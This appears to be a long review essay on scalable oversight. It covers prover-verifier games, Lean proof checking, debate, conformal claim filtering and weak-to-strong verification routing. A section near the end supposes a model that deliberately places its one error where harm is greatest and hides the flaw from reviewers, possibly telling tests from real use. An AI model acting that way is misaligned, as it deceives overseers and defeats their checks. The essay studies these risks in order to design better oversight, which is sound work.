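They tested the method on school mathematics with Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier:

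| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Decoupled game | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, but its reward made this likely by penalizing any change to the final answer. It is harder to tell whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee report that the translations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. They didn't test the translations on people.

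The legibility tax probably doesn't explain the whole gap of almost 35 points between the last two rows. The prover in the ordinary game had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. Similarly, letting a model reason freely before it formats an answer recovers much of the loss from fixed formats. The models are also small and old, and the game ran for only two rounds.

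### What the translation guarantees

Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. On a test set, 99.8% of the translations met this standard. Researchers usually call reasoning faithful only if it reflects how the model reached its answer, which this test doesn't check. If the solver guessed that the pump was 16 months overdue and the translator added a correct calculation from the three dates, the translation would pass.

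That is good enough for the overdue claim, because a reader can check the calculation without knowing how the solver found the answer. It works less well for the neglect judgement, where readers have to decide how far to trust the model. A persuasive case written afterwards by a different model does little to help them decide.

The solver's written reasoning might not show how it reached its answer either. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read models' reasoning and tried to identify which steps had influenced later ones. They were right 29% of the time on average, and nobody scored above 50%.

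The translator also has little incentive to expose the solver's mistakes. When the solver is wrong, the translator loses 2 points if it changes the answer and 2 points if its solution scores below the group average. If its solution scores above average, it loses only its normalized score. Kim and Lee compare four translations at a time, so that score can't exceed about 1.73. The translator therefore always loses less when its defense of a wrong answer scores above average than when it scores below, and it loses least when the score is only slightly above. The verifier has to catch these errors, and in this experiment the solver was wrong 43% of the time.

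### Answers without a short proof

A translator can help only if there is an argument short and simple enough for the verifier to check. Some true claims have no known argument of this kind.

Shu and colleagues give the example of comparing two networks of points joined by lines. If the networks have the same structure, a prover can show it by listing which point in one corresponds to which point in the other, and the verifier can check the list quickly. If the structures differ, nobody knows of a kind of short written proof that works in every case.

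The verifier can still check whether the two networks have different structures by questioning the prover. It secretly picks one network, shuffles the labels on its points, and asks the prover which one it picked. If the structures differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. A translator that writes a single text for the verifier to read can't use this method.

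A model can also find the right approach and still fail to produce an acceptable proof. Shu and colleagues gave AI agents 100 tasks in which a program checks the proof, including 40 that require several rounds of conversation. Over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of 21.0 of those 40, and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra completed 9.3. Among the failures examined more closely, Sol had the right method in 8 of 16 and Terra in 7 of 31. Many failures involved mistakes with the protocol or the tools.

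*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes a kind of interactive proof in which an honest prover needs only a moderate amount of computation and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the problem. These proofs work only for claims about precisely defined computations, so they can't be used to establish whether neglect helped to break a pump.

### The cost in accuracy on harder problems

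Later experiments used problems harder than school arithmetic to train models to reason in ways that other models can follow. The results suggest that much of the accuracy loss from training for checkability is avoidable.

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, cut off a model's reasoning partway and had three other models finish it. The first model earned a reward each time another reached the same answer, whether or not it was correct. They also tried rewarding correctness alone and combining both goals in one reward. Their final method, REMUL, first trains the model to reason in a way other models can follow, then trains it separately for correctness, adjusting only how it writes its final answer. The table shows their results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four sets of logic and deduction problems.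 A language model scored legibility.

| Training | Accuracy | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 93.2 |
| Followable reasoning only | 48.1% | 94.7 |
| Correctness only | 54.0% | 91.1 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 93.2 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 94.1 |

Training for either accuracy or legibility hurt the other, and training on the combined reward made accuracy worse than no training did, without improving legibility. Keeping the two goals separate preserved about two-thirds of the gain in accuracy and 60% of the gain in legibility. However, the differences in legibility are small, and the models that finished the reasoning were about as large as the model that started it, so the experiment did not test weak verifiers.

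Tandem training instead has the model being trained (the senior) write each solution together with a frozen partner (the junior). A coin toss decides which of them writes each word, and the senior learns from whether the joint solution is correct. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) tried this on school mathematics with a senior that used a special notation its junior didn't know. The share of the senior's solutions with that notation fell from 99% to 0% within 20 updates. Its accuracy stayed above the junior's, but that is a low bar because the senior started at 39% and the junior at 24%.

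In a stricter comparison on competition mathematics, *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that a senior model trained in tandem with a junior solved about as many problems alone as one trained in the usual way. When each senior alternated reasoning steps with the junior, the tandem-trained senior kept 99.8% of its solo score, compared with 94.3% for the other. There was therefore little sign that tandem training reduced solo performance, but the junior was a copy of the senior from before training, so the gap in ability between them was modest. Continuing a solution is also a different skill from finding a mistake in it. Jiao and colleagues note that the pair may succeed because one model corrects the other or partly solves the problem independently.

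### Whether stronger models are harder to follow

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested existing models without training them to be legible. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They gave two small models, with about 1 and 4 billion parameters, longer and longer portions of the reasoning and asked them to finish it. Transfer utility is the small models' average accuracy across these portions.

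More accurate models tended to have slightly lower transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.35. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked near the bottom for transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking, among the most accurate at 70%, ranked first. A model can therefore be accurate and still reason legibly, although Kimi's reasoning was also among the longest. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) likewise finds only a weak link between a model's ability and how informative its reasoning is, and the link's direction varies by model and subject.

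Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether transfer utility predicts how well a small model can check finished reasoning. On mathematics, more legible reasoning by this measure went with higher precision, the share of rejected solutions that were actually wrong, with correlations of about 0.9. On logic questions with planted errors, transfer utility predicted precision but not the share of errors the small model caught. On science questions, no link remained after they controlled for the length of the reasoning, probably because the small models didn't know enough science to check the facts.

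### When the verifier lacks the knowledge

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) found the same limit with much stronger models and no training. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five short claims. The verifier can accept, reject or challenge a claim, and the prover can then defend or change its answer. The table shows results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. "Accepted" means that the verifier accepted the answer and the prover never changed it. The last column follows from the other three.

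| Prover and verifier | Accepted | Correct among accepted | Correct among the rest | Correct answers not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% | 41% |

Accepted answers are much more reliable in the second and third rows, but the overseer has to set aside more than 40% of the correct answers to get that reliability. In the third row, the answers set aside were nearly as good as those accepted, so the overseer gained little by setting them aside.

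On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, only 15.2% of the answers Haiku accepted were correct, compared with 22.3% of the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it knew something about and accepted those it couldn't assess. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, 59.0% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 31.0% of the rest. Clear steps can help a verifier find a faulty inference, but they can't supply the facts it lacks.

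### Conclusions that a fixed question cannot test

All these experiments ask questions with a single correct answer, so they measure accuracy cost but reveal little about omission cost.

An open question could lead the prover to leave out a conclusion. Suppose a developer ran the ordinary game with the question "What happened to the pump?" and counted an answer as correct if everything in it was true. A list of the three dates would be correct, and so would the same list with the overdue claim added. The helpful prover would get a higher reward for whichever answer the verifier scored higher, so if the verifier's lower confidence in the overdue claim reduced the score, training would favor the list without it.

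In the decoupled game, the verifier would have no influence on the solver, so the solver could go on stating the overdue claim and the neglect judgement, as long as whoever graded its answers during training gave credit for them. The translator might still drop both, and a faithfulness test that compares only final answers would not catch this. But researchers could compare the solver's text with the translator's to see which true conclusions had disappeared and how many hops each one had.

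## Splitting long reasoning into steps a weak verifier can check

A verifier can check a conclusion without grasping it as a whole if the model writes out every inference and names its premises, because the verifier can then test the inferences one at a time. Thousands of these small steps can add up to a conclusion that no source contains, so an overseer would get reliable checks without giving up such conclusions. This already works in mathematics, where the largest examples date from 2026.

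### Proofs that a program checks step by step

Lean is a programming language in which people and models write proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a finished proof follows from the statements before it by a rule of logic, a definition or an earlier theorem. Given "every multiple of 4 is even" and "12 is a multiple of 4", it accepts the step to "12 is even". It rejects the step from the same premises to "12 is a multiple of 3", which is true but doesn't follow from them.

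A proof assistant's kernel is a weak verifier because it could never have found the proofs it checks. But it almost never accepts an invalid step, because that would require a bug in the kernel or a contradiction in the axioms. It also rejects sound arguments that skip steps. The proof's author can fix these by adding the missing steps, which makes the proof longer but keeps the conclusion.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a Lean-checked proof that settled the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a central open problem in quantum computing. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values stay between 0 and 1. Under the conjecture, every such polynomial with degree d and variance v has at least one input bit that, when flipped, changes the polynomial's value on average by at least a fixed power of v/d.

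The chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" after T looks at its input is a polynomial of this kind, with a degree of at most 2T. An ordinary computer can read the influential bit, work out the polynomial that remains, and repeat until the value hardly varies. A quantum computer therefore can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary computer.

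According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the problem, had not yet understood the proof when it came out, and an attempted solution from 2019 had turned out to be wrong. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he says he believes the new proof because Lean had checked it and experts had gone through the argument and understood it.

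The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how long such a chain can get. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, several mathematicians spent two months checking it before a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. The corrected version filled 129 pages. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 a team of Claude agents took 11 days to turn a simplified version of that argument into 13 million lines of Lean, with about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who was working on a Lean proof of the same theorem, compiled the code and ran an independent check on it. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard writes that the code passed, although it took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Lean's entire mathematics library.

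An even longer proof followed in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean (reported in Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). No person could check that many lines by hand. At least in mathematics, checking one small step at a time has not kept models from reaching very deep conclusions.

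### What Lean doesn't check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose a pump was due for service in month 27 and failed in month 43, so service was 43 − 27 = 16 months overdue. If the author reverses the subtraction, Lean evaluates 27 − 43 as 0, because its natural numbers can't go below zero. Lean would then accept a valid proof that service was 0 months overdue.

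For Fermat's Last Theorem this risk is small, because the statement takes one line and mathematicians know what it should look like. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that this line was the only mathematics people wrote. A separate program confirmed that the line matches the version in Mathlib, Lean's user-maintained mathematics library.

Readers can be less sure what the intermediate statements mean. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used pairs of AI agents to compare some of them with the papers behind the proof. The papers define a "modular" curve by certain equivalent geometric properties, while the Lean code requires certain numbers computed from the curve to match the coefficients of a special function. Asher didn't find a Lean theorem connecting the two definitions. The difference doesn't weaken the final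 theorem, but someone who reused the intermediate result could think Lean had checked more than it has.

Ordinary claims are harder to translate than theorems. "Overdue" could refer to months on the calendar or to hours of running time, and a proof that uses one meaning doesn't establish the claim under the other. In their survey, Kekatos and colleagues found no work that formally specifies how to write a claim in checkable form. Lean also does not check the facts of a case. If the maintenance file has the wrong date for the last service, a proof that starts from that date is still valid.

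A proof that satisfies Lean may be of little use to a reader. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with Lean certificates. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on one of the problems, compared the text to something written by a person on psychedelics.

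Readers do better with a second text that explains the proof. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, reorganized PSI's proof into four main steps and accepted weaker numerical bounds to make the ideas clearer. This kind of rewriting takes scarce expertise, since they are specialists and also had help from Anthropic's public models. But the Lean certificate had settled whether the theorem was true, so they could concentrate on explaining it.

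### Claims that name their premises

The parts of a Lean proof form a graph, in which each theorem points to the earlier results it uses. A list of atomic claims has no such pointers, so a verifier has to find the support for each claim again. Here is the pump answer as a graph:

| | Claim | Premises | What the verifier has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The last recorded service was in March 2019. | Source 1 | One passage |
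| B | Service is due every 24 months. | Source 2 | One passage |
| C | The pump failed in July 2022. | Source 3 | One passage |
| D | Nobody serviced the pump after March 2019. | Assumption | Whether the records are complete |
| E | Service was due in March 2021. | A, B | An addition |
| F | The pump was 16 months overdue for service when it failed. | C, D, E | A subtraction |
| G | Pumps without maintenance are more likely to fail. | General knowledge | An engineering reference |
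| H | Neglect probably contributed to the failure. | F, G | A judgement |

As with the form that lists each record's premises, the verifier can read C, D and E together instead of searching for them. The graph also states claim D explicitly, which was only implicit in the original sentence. If an invoice for a service in 2021 turned up, an engineer could see at once that D, F and H no longer hold and that the other claims still do.

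Graphs also help authors. The Claude agents' first attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of what they had already established. They succeeded after moving to a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements under it. Other agents usually checked a new statement before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. The platform may no longer be necessary. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a rerun in which 1,000 agents with an ordinary shared database took 28.7 hours and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. Those agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier proof, so part of the splitting was already done.

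### Small errors over many steps

Lean can check proofs with millions of steps because its error rate per step is almost zero. Verifiers for ordinary text are less reliable. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, a correct ten-step argument passes only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), while a correct single-step claim passes 95% of the time. A small error rate therefore creates a large bias against long arguments, even if the verifier treats every step alike. To pass 95% of correct ten-step arguments, it could reject no more than about 0.5% of correct steps.

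The overseer could allow one rejected step per argument. About 91% of correct ten-step arguments would then pass. But more bad arguments would pass too. If a bad argument has one flawed step, which the verifier catches 80% of the time, its chance of passing is 13% when every step must be accepted and 69% when one rejection is allowed, because the flawed step is often the only one rejected.

A better remedy is to let the writer revise a rejected step before continuing, as Lean's users do. *SAFE* tests this on questions that require facts from several passages. A model writes one step, and a trained verifier with 8 billion parameters checks it against the passages. If the verifier rejects the step, it explains the error and suggests a correction, and the model can try up to three more times. The table shows the average accuracy of five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The last column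 shows the share of questions that the researchers removed beforehand because they could not find a chain of single-fact steps leading to the answer.

| Questions | No verifier | Model checks itself | Separate verifier | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 85.5% | 83.7% | 90.3% | 3.1% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 80.8% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 7.2% |
| MuSiQue | 63.9% | 63.3% | 75.6% | 14.2% |

Checking each step made the models better at connecting facts, and the gain was largest on MuSiQue, where the reasoning chains are longest. This is direct evidence that small checkable steps don't always make models worse at synthesis. Self-checking didn't help, probably because a model tends to miss its own mistakes.

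The verifier was about as capable as the models it checked, and its suggestions contributed more than its explanations of what was wrong, so part of the gain may come from having a second model help with the answer. With the stronger GPT-5.4 mini, average accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.0%, but accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 82% to 80%. These figures come from only 100 questions per dataset.

MuSiQue also lost the largest share of its questions before the test. Some were flawed, with missing facts or ambiguous names. Others may have had sound answers that single-fact steps couldn't express. The accuracy figures exclude both kinds, so they can't measure what is lost when reasoning doesn't fit the format.

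A further experiment suggests that a rejection can also prompt a search for missing evidence. The researchers removed one necessary passage from each question and trained the verifier to write a search query when evidence was missing. Accuracy rose from 44.9% without the search to 85.8% with it. In the pump case, a verifier that lacked source 2 could search for the service schedule, and the model could keep its claim that service was overdue.

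### Filters that delete uncertain claims

If nobody can repair a doubtful claim, a program can delete it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to do this with a guarantee on the error rate. The method works as follows:

1. A language model splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score, partly by comparing it with other answers to the same question.
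2. People label the claims in the answers to n sample questions. For each answer, a program finds the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is correct, and stays correct at any higher threshold.
3. The program sorts these n thresholds from low to high and picks number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the developer will tolerate.
4. For a new answer, the program deletes the claims that don't clear this threshold.

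With 99 sample questions and α = 0.1, the program picks the 90th threshold. If the new question comes from the same source as the samples, the threshold it needs is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It is therefore no higher than the 90th with a probability of at least 90%. In general,

1 − α ≤ P(every remaining claim is correct) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit also requires that no two thresholds are equal.

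On GPT-4's answers, this raised the share of fully correct outputs from 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% for factual questions and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims.

The guarantee covers false claims but not missing ones, so an empty answer counts as correct. The share of claims kept also counts a date as much as a conclusion. The 90% is an average, so it would hold even if the filter succeeded on 98% of answers to four-fifths of the questions and only 58% of answers to the rest, which might be the ones that need synthesis. The filter's output also depends on the labelers' standard. If they mark the neglect judgement as unsupported, the threshold has to rise until that judgement is removed, along with any true claims that score lower.

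Deleting claims one at a time can also break an argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model worked out a line's slope in two ways, set the expressions equal and solved for an unknown. The filter deleted the second expression but kept the sentence that begins "Setting these equal". Every remaining claim was true, but a reader could no longer follow the argument.

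Their alternative, coherent factuality, requires each claim to follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which. The filter can keep a claim only if it also keeps everything that claim depends on. The calibration works as before. On mathematics problems, the method reached 90% factuality by this stricter standard while keeping at least 80% of the claims. The outputs were about as complete as those of the simpler filter.

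Under this rule, a filter that deletes a claim must also delete everything that depends on it, so any deletion removes at least one claim at the end of the graph. In the pump graph, all the lines lead to H, the neglect judgement, so deleting any claim also removes H. Deleting E would remove the overdue claim as well. A filter could keep 80% of the claims in every answer and still delete the final conclusion each time.

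Most of these deletions may be justified, since a conclusion is only as reliable as its premises. But wrongly rejecting a step near the start of a long argument removes many more steps under this rule than under the simpler one. Rubin-Toles and colleagues reduced this loss by giving the surviving steps back to the model and asking it to finish the solution, which further improved factuality.

### Splitting the question before anyone answers it

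Unlike these methods, which split reasoning that a model has already written, factored cognition splits the task first. The research organization Ought popularized the term for the idea that many people, each working briefly on one small question, could together solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Factored cognition is a form of decomposition-based oversight, in which a weak verifier checks a large piece of work by checking its parts.

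In 2023 Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried a version of this with language models. One copy of the model broke a question into simpler ones, separate copies answered each without seeing the rest, and a final step combined the answers. They compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and also tested whether the written reasoning was faithful. For example, planting a mistake in faithful reasoning should change the model's answer. Rubin-Toles and colleagues summarize the outcome as a slight loss of accuracy and a large gain in faithfulness. The models are old, so the size of that tradeoff may have changed.

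Isolation explains both effects. A copy given only the question "When was the last service?" can't slant its answer toward an expected conclusion, but it also can't take into account that another copy has just read an invoice for a service in 2021. Someone has to think to ask whether the records agree, and that question may only occur to a reader who has seen all of them.

### Letting an opponent choose what to check

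Checking every part of a large argument can take too long even if each part is easy. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, has two models defend different answers and direct the judge's attention to where they disagree. When one makes a claim too large for the judge to check, the other names the part it disputes, and they then argue about that part. Suppose a claim rests on ten others, each of those on ten more, and so on for four levels. Checking the whole bottom level would take 10,000 checks, but a debate follows a single path down, so the judge checks only one claim there.

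Complexity theory describes what this can achieve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a written proof that a verifier can check in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger.

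A board game shows the difference between checking a full written proof and judging a debate. Suppose a game without draws always ends after 40 moves, with ten options at every turn, and the question is whether White can force a win. A complete written proof would need a reply to every possible sequence of Black's 20 moves, and there are 10²⁰ of those. In a debate, one model plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge looks only at the final position. If both models play perfectly, White wins only if White can force a win, so the judge can answer the question from a single game.

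Deciding who wins some games of this kind, on boards of any size, is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. A judge limited to polynomial time can therefore decide every problem in the class by watching two perfect debaters. The judge can decide the same problems with a single prover by asking it random questions, as in the example of the two shuffled networks. In theory, interaction lets a weak verifier check conclusions that have no short written proof, but perfect play can require an enormous amount of computing.

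In experiments with language models, debate has helped most clearly when the debaters had evidence the judge lacked. In 2024 Khan and colleagues had pairs of models debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read, with a tool that marked genuine quotations. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. Kenton and colleagues tested more kinds of task in the same year. Debate beat direct answering when the judge lacked a text that the debaters had. Results were mixed on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge saw everything but reasoned less well than the debaters. These experiments gave less evidence that debate lets a judge follow reasoning beyond its own ability, although today's models might do better.

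In both experiments the debaters argued for answers that the researchers had supplied, although Kenton and colleagues let some debaters choose which one to defend. Neither experiment could show whether a model that expects a debate would volunteer a difficult conclusion.

### A flaw that nobody can find

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described a problem with debate that they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater argues for a false conclusion in, say, 100 plausible steps. At least one step must be wrong, but neither debater knows which. If only one is wrong, the honest debater has a 1% chance of finding it by challenging a step at random. Otherwise, the judge sees a correct step and sides with the dishonest debater.

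The judge could respond to the risk of hidden flaws by distrusting all long arguments, but would then reject sound ones too. This would create the same bias against deep conclusions as a verifier that makes small errors at each step. Lean avoids the problem because it checks every step, so no one has to point out the flawed one.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution called prover-estimator debate. The prover splits a claim into parts, and the estimator gives a probability for each part. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. The estimator can cast doubt on a flawed argument without finding the flaw. In a 100-step argument, for example, it can give each step a probability of 99%, which makes the conclusion only 37% likely if the errors are independent. To raise that probability, the prover has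 to name a step whose estimate is clearly wrong, which it can't reliably do if it doesn't know where the flaw is.

"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent. The most important assumption is stability, which means that small changes in the estimated probabilities of the steps don't change the conclusion's probability much. Long chains in which every step is essential are not stable. If the estimate for each of 100 steps rises from 99% to 99.95%, the conclusion's probability rises from 37% to 95%. Even if all 100 steps are correct, an honest prover may be unable to show that each deserves 99.95% rather than 99%. The guarantee is more useful for arguments with some redundancy, such as those in which three independent lines of evidence support the conclusion.

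### Judgements that rest on many weak signs

Some conclusions don't depend on any single step. Suppose an engineer puts the odds that neglect contributed to a pump's failure at 1 to 10, then finds ten signs of neglect, such as dark oil and a worn seal. Suppose also that each sign is twice as likely if neglect contributed as if it didn't. Any one sign raises the odds only to 2 to 10, a probability of 17%, so a verifier that checks whether each sign is enough to support the conclusion would reject all ten. But if the signs are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the probability to 99%.

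The engineer could write this out in steps, giving a ratio for each sign and multiplying the ratios at the end. Lean could check the multiplication, but a verifier would have to judge the ratios, and small errors in them build up quickly. If every ratio is 1.5 instead of 2, the probability falls to 85%, and if every ratio is 1.2, it falls to 38%. The steps also assume that the signs are independent, but dark oil and a worn seal may both come from a single leak. To judge whether the signs are independent, the verifier has to consider them together again.

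An engineer who has opened hundreds of failed pumps may estimate the total more accurately than they can estimate any of the ten ratios. An overseer could then learn more by comparing that engineer's past judgements with what later inspections found than by checking the steps.

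## Weighing lost conclusions against better oversight

An overseer can calculate an error rate from a record of past judgements. With that rate and rough values for a correct conclusion and a wrong one, the overseer can decide whether to let a model state conclusions that a weak verifier can't confirm.

### When a conclusion is worth the risk

Suppose a model adds five synthesized conclusions to a report, and 15% of such conclusions are wrong. On average, 4.25 of the five are correct and 0.75 are wrong. If each correct one is worth 3 units to the reader, together they add 12.75 units. If reviewers catch half the errors, 0.375 errors per report get through. Let h be the harm from one uncaught error. The net gain is

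12.75 − 0.375h,

so allowing the conclusions pays until h reaches 34. If nobody catches any errors, the gain is 12.75 − 0.75h, and allowing them pays only until h reaches 17.

In general, if a conclusion is wrong with probability e, reviewers catch a share c of the errors, and a correct conclusion is worth v, the break-even harm is

h₀ = (1 − e)v / [e(1 − c)].

The break-even harm does not depend on the number of conclusions. It doubles from 34 to 68 if the catch rate rises from 50% to 75%, and rises from 34 to 114 if the error rate instead falls from 15% to 5%.

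Real verifiers also reject correct conclusions. Suppose the check that catches half the errors also removes 30% of the correct conclusions:

| Policy | Net gain | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Allow every conclusion unchecked | 12.75 − 0.75h | h is below 10.2 |
| Keep those the verifier accepts | 8.93 − 0.375h | h is between 10.2 and 23.8 |
| Allow none | 0 | h is above 23.8 |

If the verifier stopped rejecting correct conclusions, the middle policy would be best up to 34. With better verifiers, a developer can therefore justify synthesis in a wider range of uses.

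The value v should include what the reader loses when a conclusion is missing. An engineer who never learns that the pump was overdue may leave other pumps unserviced. The harm h is an average over uncaught errors, so rare disasters can raise it a lot. If 99 of every 100 uncaught errors do 5 units of harm and the other does 5,000, the average is about 55. The overseer should then forbid the conclusions, even though nearly all the errors do little harm.

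### When a model chooses its errors

This calculation assumes that errors are accidental and that their likelihood doesn't depend on how much harm they would do or how easily reviewers could spot them. That assumption would be false for a model that deliberately misled its overseers.

Suppose a model states 1,000 conclusions, each worth 3 units if correct, and exactly one is wrong. An error in any of 999 conclusions would lose 10 units, and an error in the remaining one would lose 100,000. An accidental error is equally likely to fall anywhere, so the average loss is about 110 units, or 55 if reviewers catch half of such errors. The correct conclusions are worth far more, at 2,997 units. A strategic model would put its one error where the loss is largest and support it with an argument whose flaw reviewers would miss. The loss would then be 100,000 units, although the error rate is 0.1% in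 both cases. On these numbers, a 3% chance that the model is strategic is enough to cancel the expected gain.

The overseer needs to know the most harmful false conclusion that could pass the check. Soundness in prover-verifier games is a worst-case condition of this kind. Measuring the error rate more carefully wouldn't reveal the worst case, especially if the model could tell tests from real use. Strict limits make the worst case less harmful because a reviewer can check a false date against its source, but may have nothing to check a false judgement about causes against.

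Checks on single facts are less useful against selective reporting. A model restricted to single facts could mention a worn seal and leave out a missed service, leading an engineer to blame the seal even though every claim passed. If the model had to state its conclusion and its premises, a reviewer would at least have an argument to dispute.

### Strict limits or labelled uncertainty

Strict limits are easiest to justify where a wrong inference could do serious harm. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026) examines what language models infer about young people's mental health from their social media conversations. The models' reasoning often turned an observed event into a stronger psychological claim. A cautious developer could have the model quote the relevant messages and leave the interpretation to a clinician.

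*Seeing Is Not Knowing* instead suggests that systems separate what they observed, what they inferred and what remains unestablished, though nobody has yet evaluated this in the paper's setting. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) make a broader case for labels in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*. For example, no single passage in a company's quarterly report can settle whether the company is doing well, because the answer depends on what counts as doing well. A ban on synthesis would leave readers to work out the answer themselves.

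They also point out that a plain "supported" label can hide an assumption. When they asked four commercial systems for a fictional company's revenue, one gave the report's "total revenue" figure as "revenue", which may not be what the user meant. They would label each statement as a quotation, a paraphrase, a deduction, an induction or a claim that depends on further assumptions.

Much of the disagreement is about how readers respond to labels. Labels reduce the harm from errors if they make readers check inferences more carefully, which raises the catch rate c. If readers ignore the labels or take them as reassurance, the case for strict limits is stronger.

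### Sending doubtful claims to a stronger verifier

An overseer can also reserve careful checking for the claims that need it. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study a policy in which a weak verifier scores each answer between 0 and 1. The policy accepts answers that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to a strong verifier.

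To see why two thresholds make sense, suppose the scores are calibrated, so that 70% of answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. Assign a loss of 1 to running a strong check, 10 to accepting a wrong answer, and 4 to rejecting a correct one. For an answer with score w, the expected loss is 10(1 − w) from accepting and 4w from rejecting. Accepting therefore has the lowest expected loss when w is above 0.9, rejecting does when w is below 0.25, and a strong check does in between. If the loss from accepting a wrong answer were 100, the upper threshold would rise to 0.99.

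Calibration alone doesn't make a verifier useful. If 60% of all answers are correct, a verifier that scores every answer 0.6 is calibrated but doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The policy saves money only if many scores are close to 0 or 1.

Kiyani and colleagues use three measures:

- Type I error is the share of wrong answers that the policy accepts without a strong check.
- Type II error is the share of correct answers that it rejects without a strong check.
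- Strong-verification frequency is the share of all answers that it sends to the strong verifier.

Their algorithm doesn't assume calibrated scores. The developer sets a target α for the first error and β for the second, and the algorithm adjusts the thresholds as results come in. When the strong verifier finds a wrong answer, the upper threshold moves

- up by η(1 − α)/q if the answer's score was above it, or
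- down by ηα/q if it wasn't.

Here η is the step size and q is the probability that the policy sends an answer in that score range to the strong verifier. When α is 0.15, the upward steps are proportional to 0.85 and the downward steps to 0.15, so the upper threshold settles where about 15% of wrong answers score above it. The lower threshold works the same way for correct answers.

The policy also sends a few random answers from the accept and reject ranges to the strong verifier. Without these checks, it could keep rejecting good answers and never detect the error.

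The algorithm worked well on small Sudoku puzzles, where a model proposed one digit at a time:

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong verifier at every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Two thresholds, both targets 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
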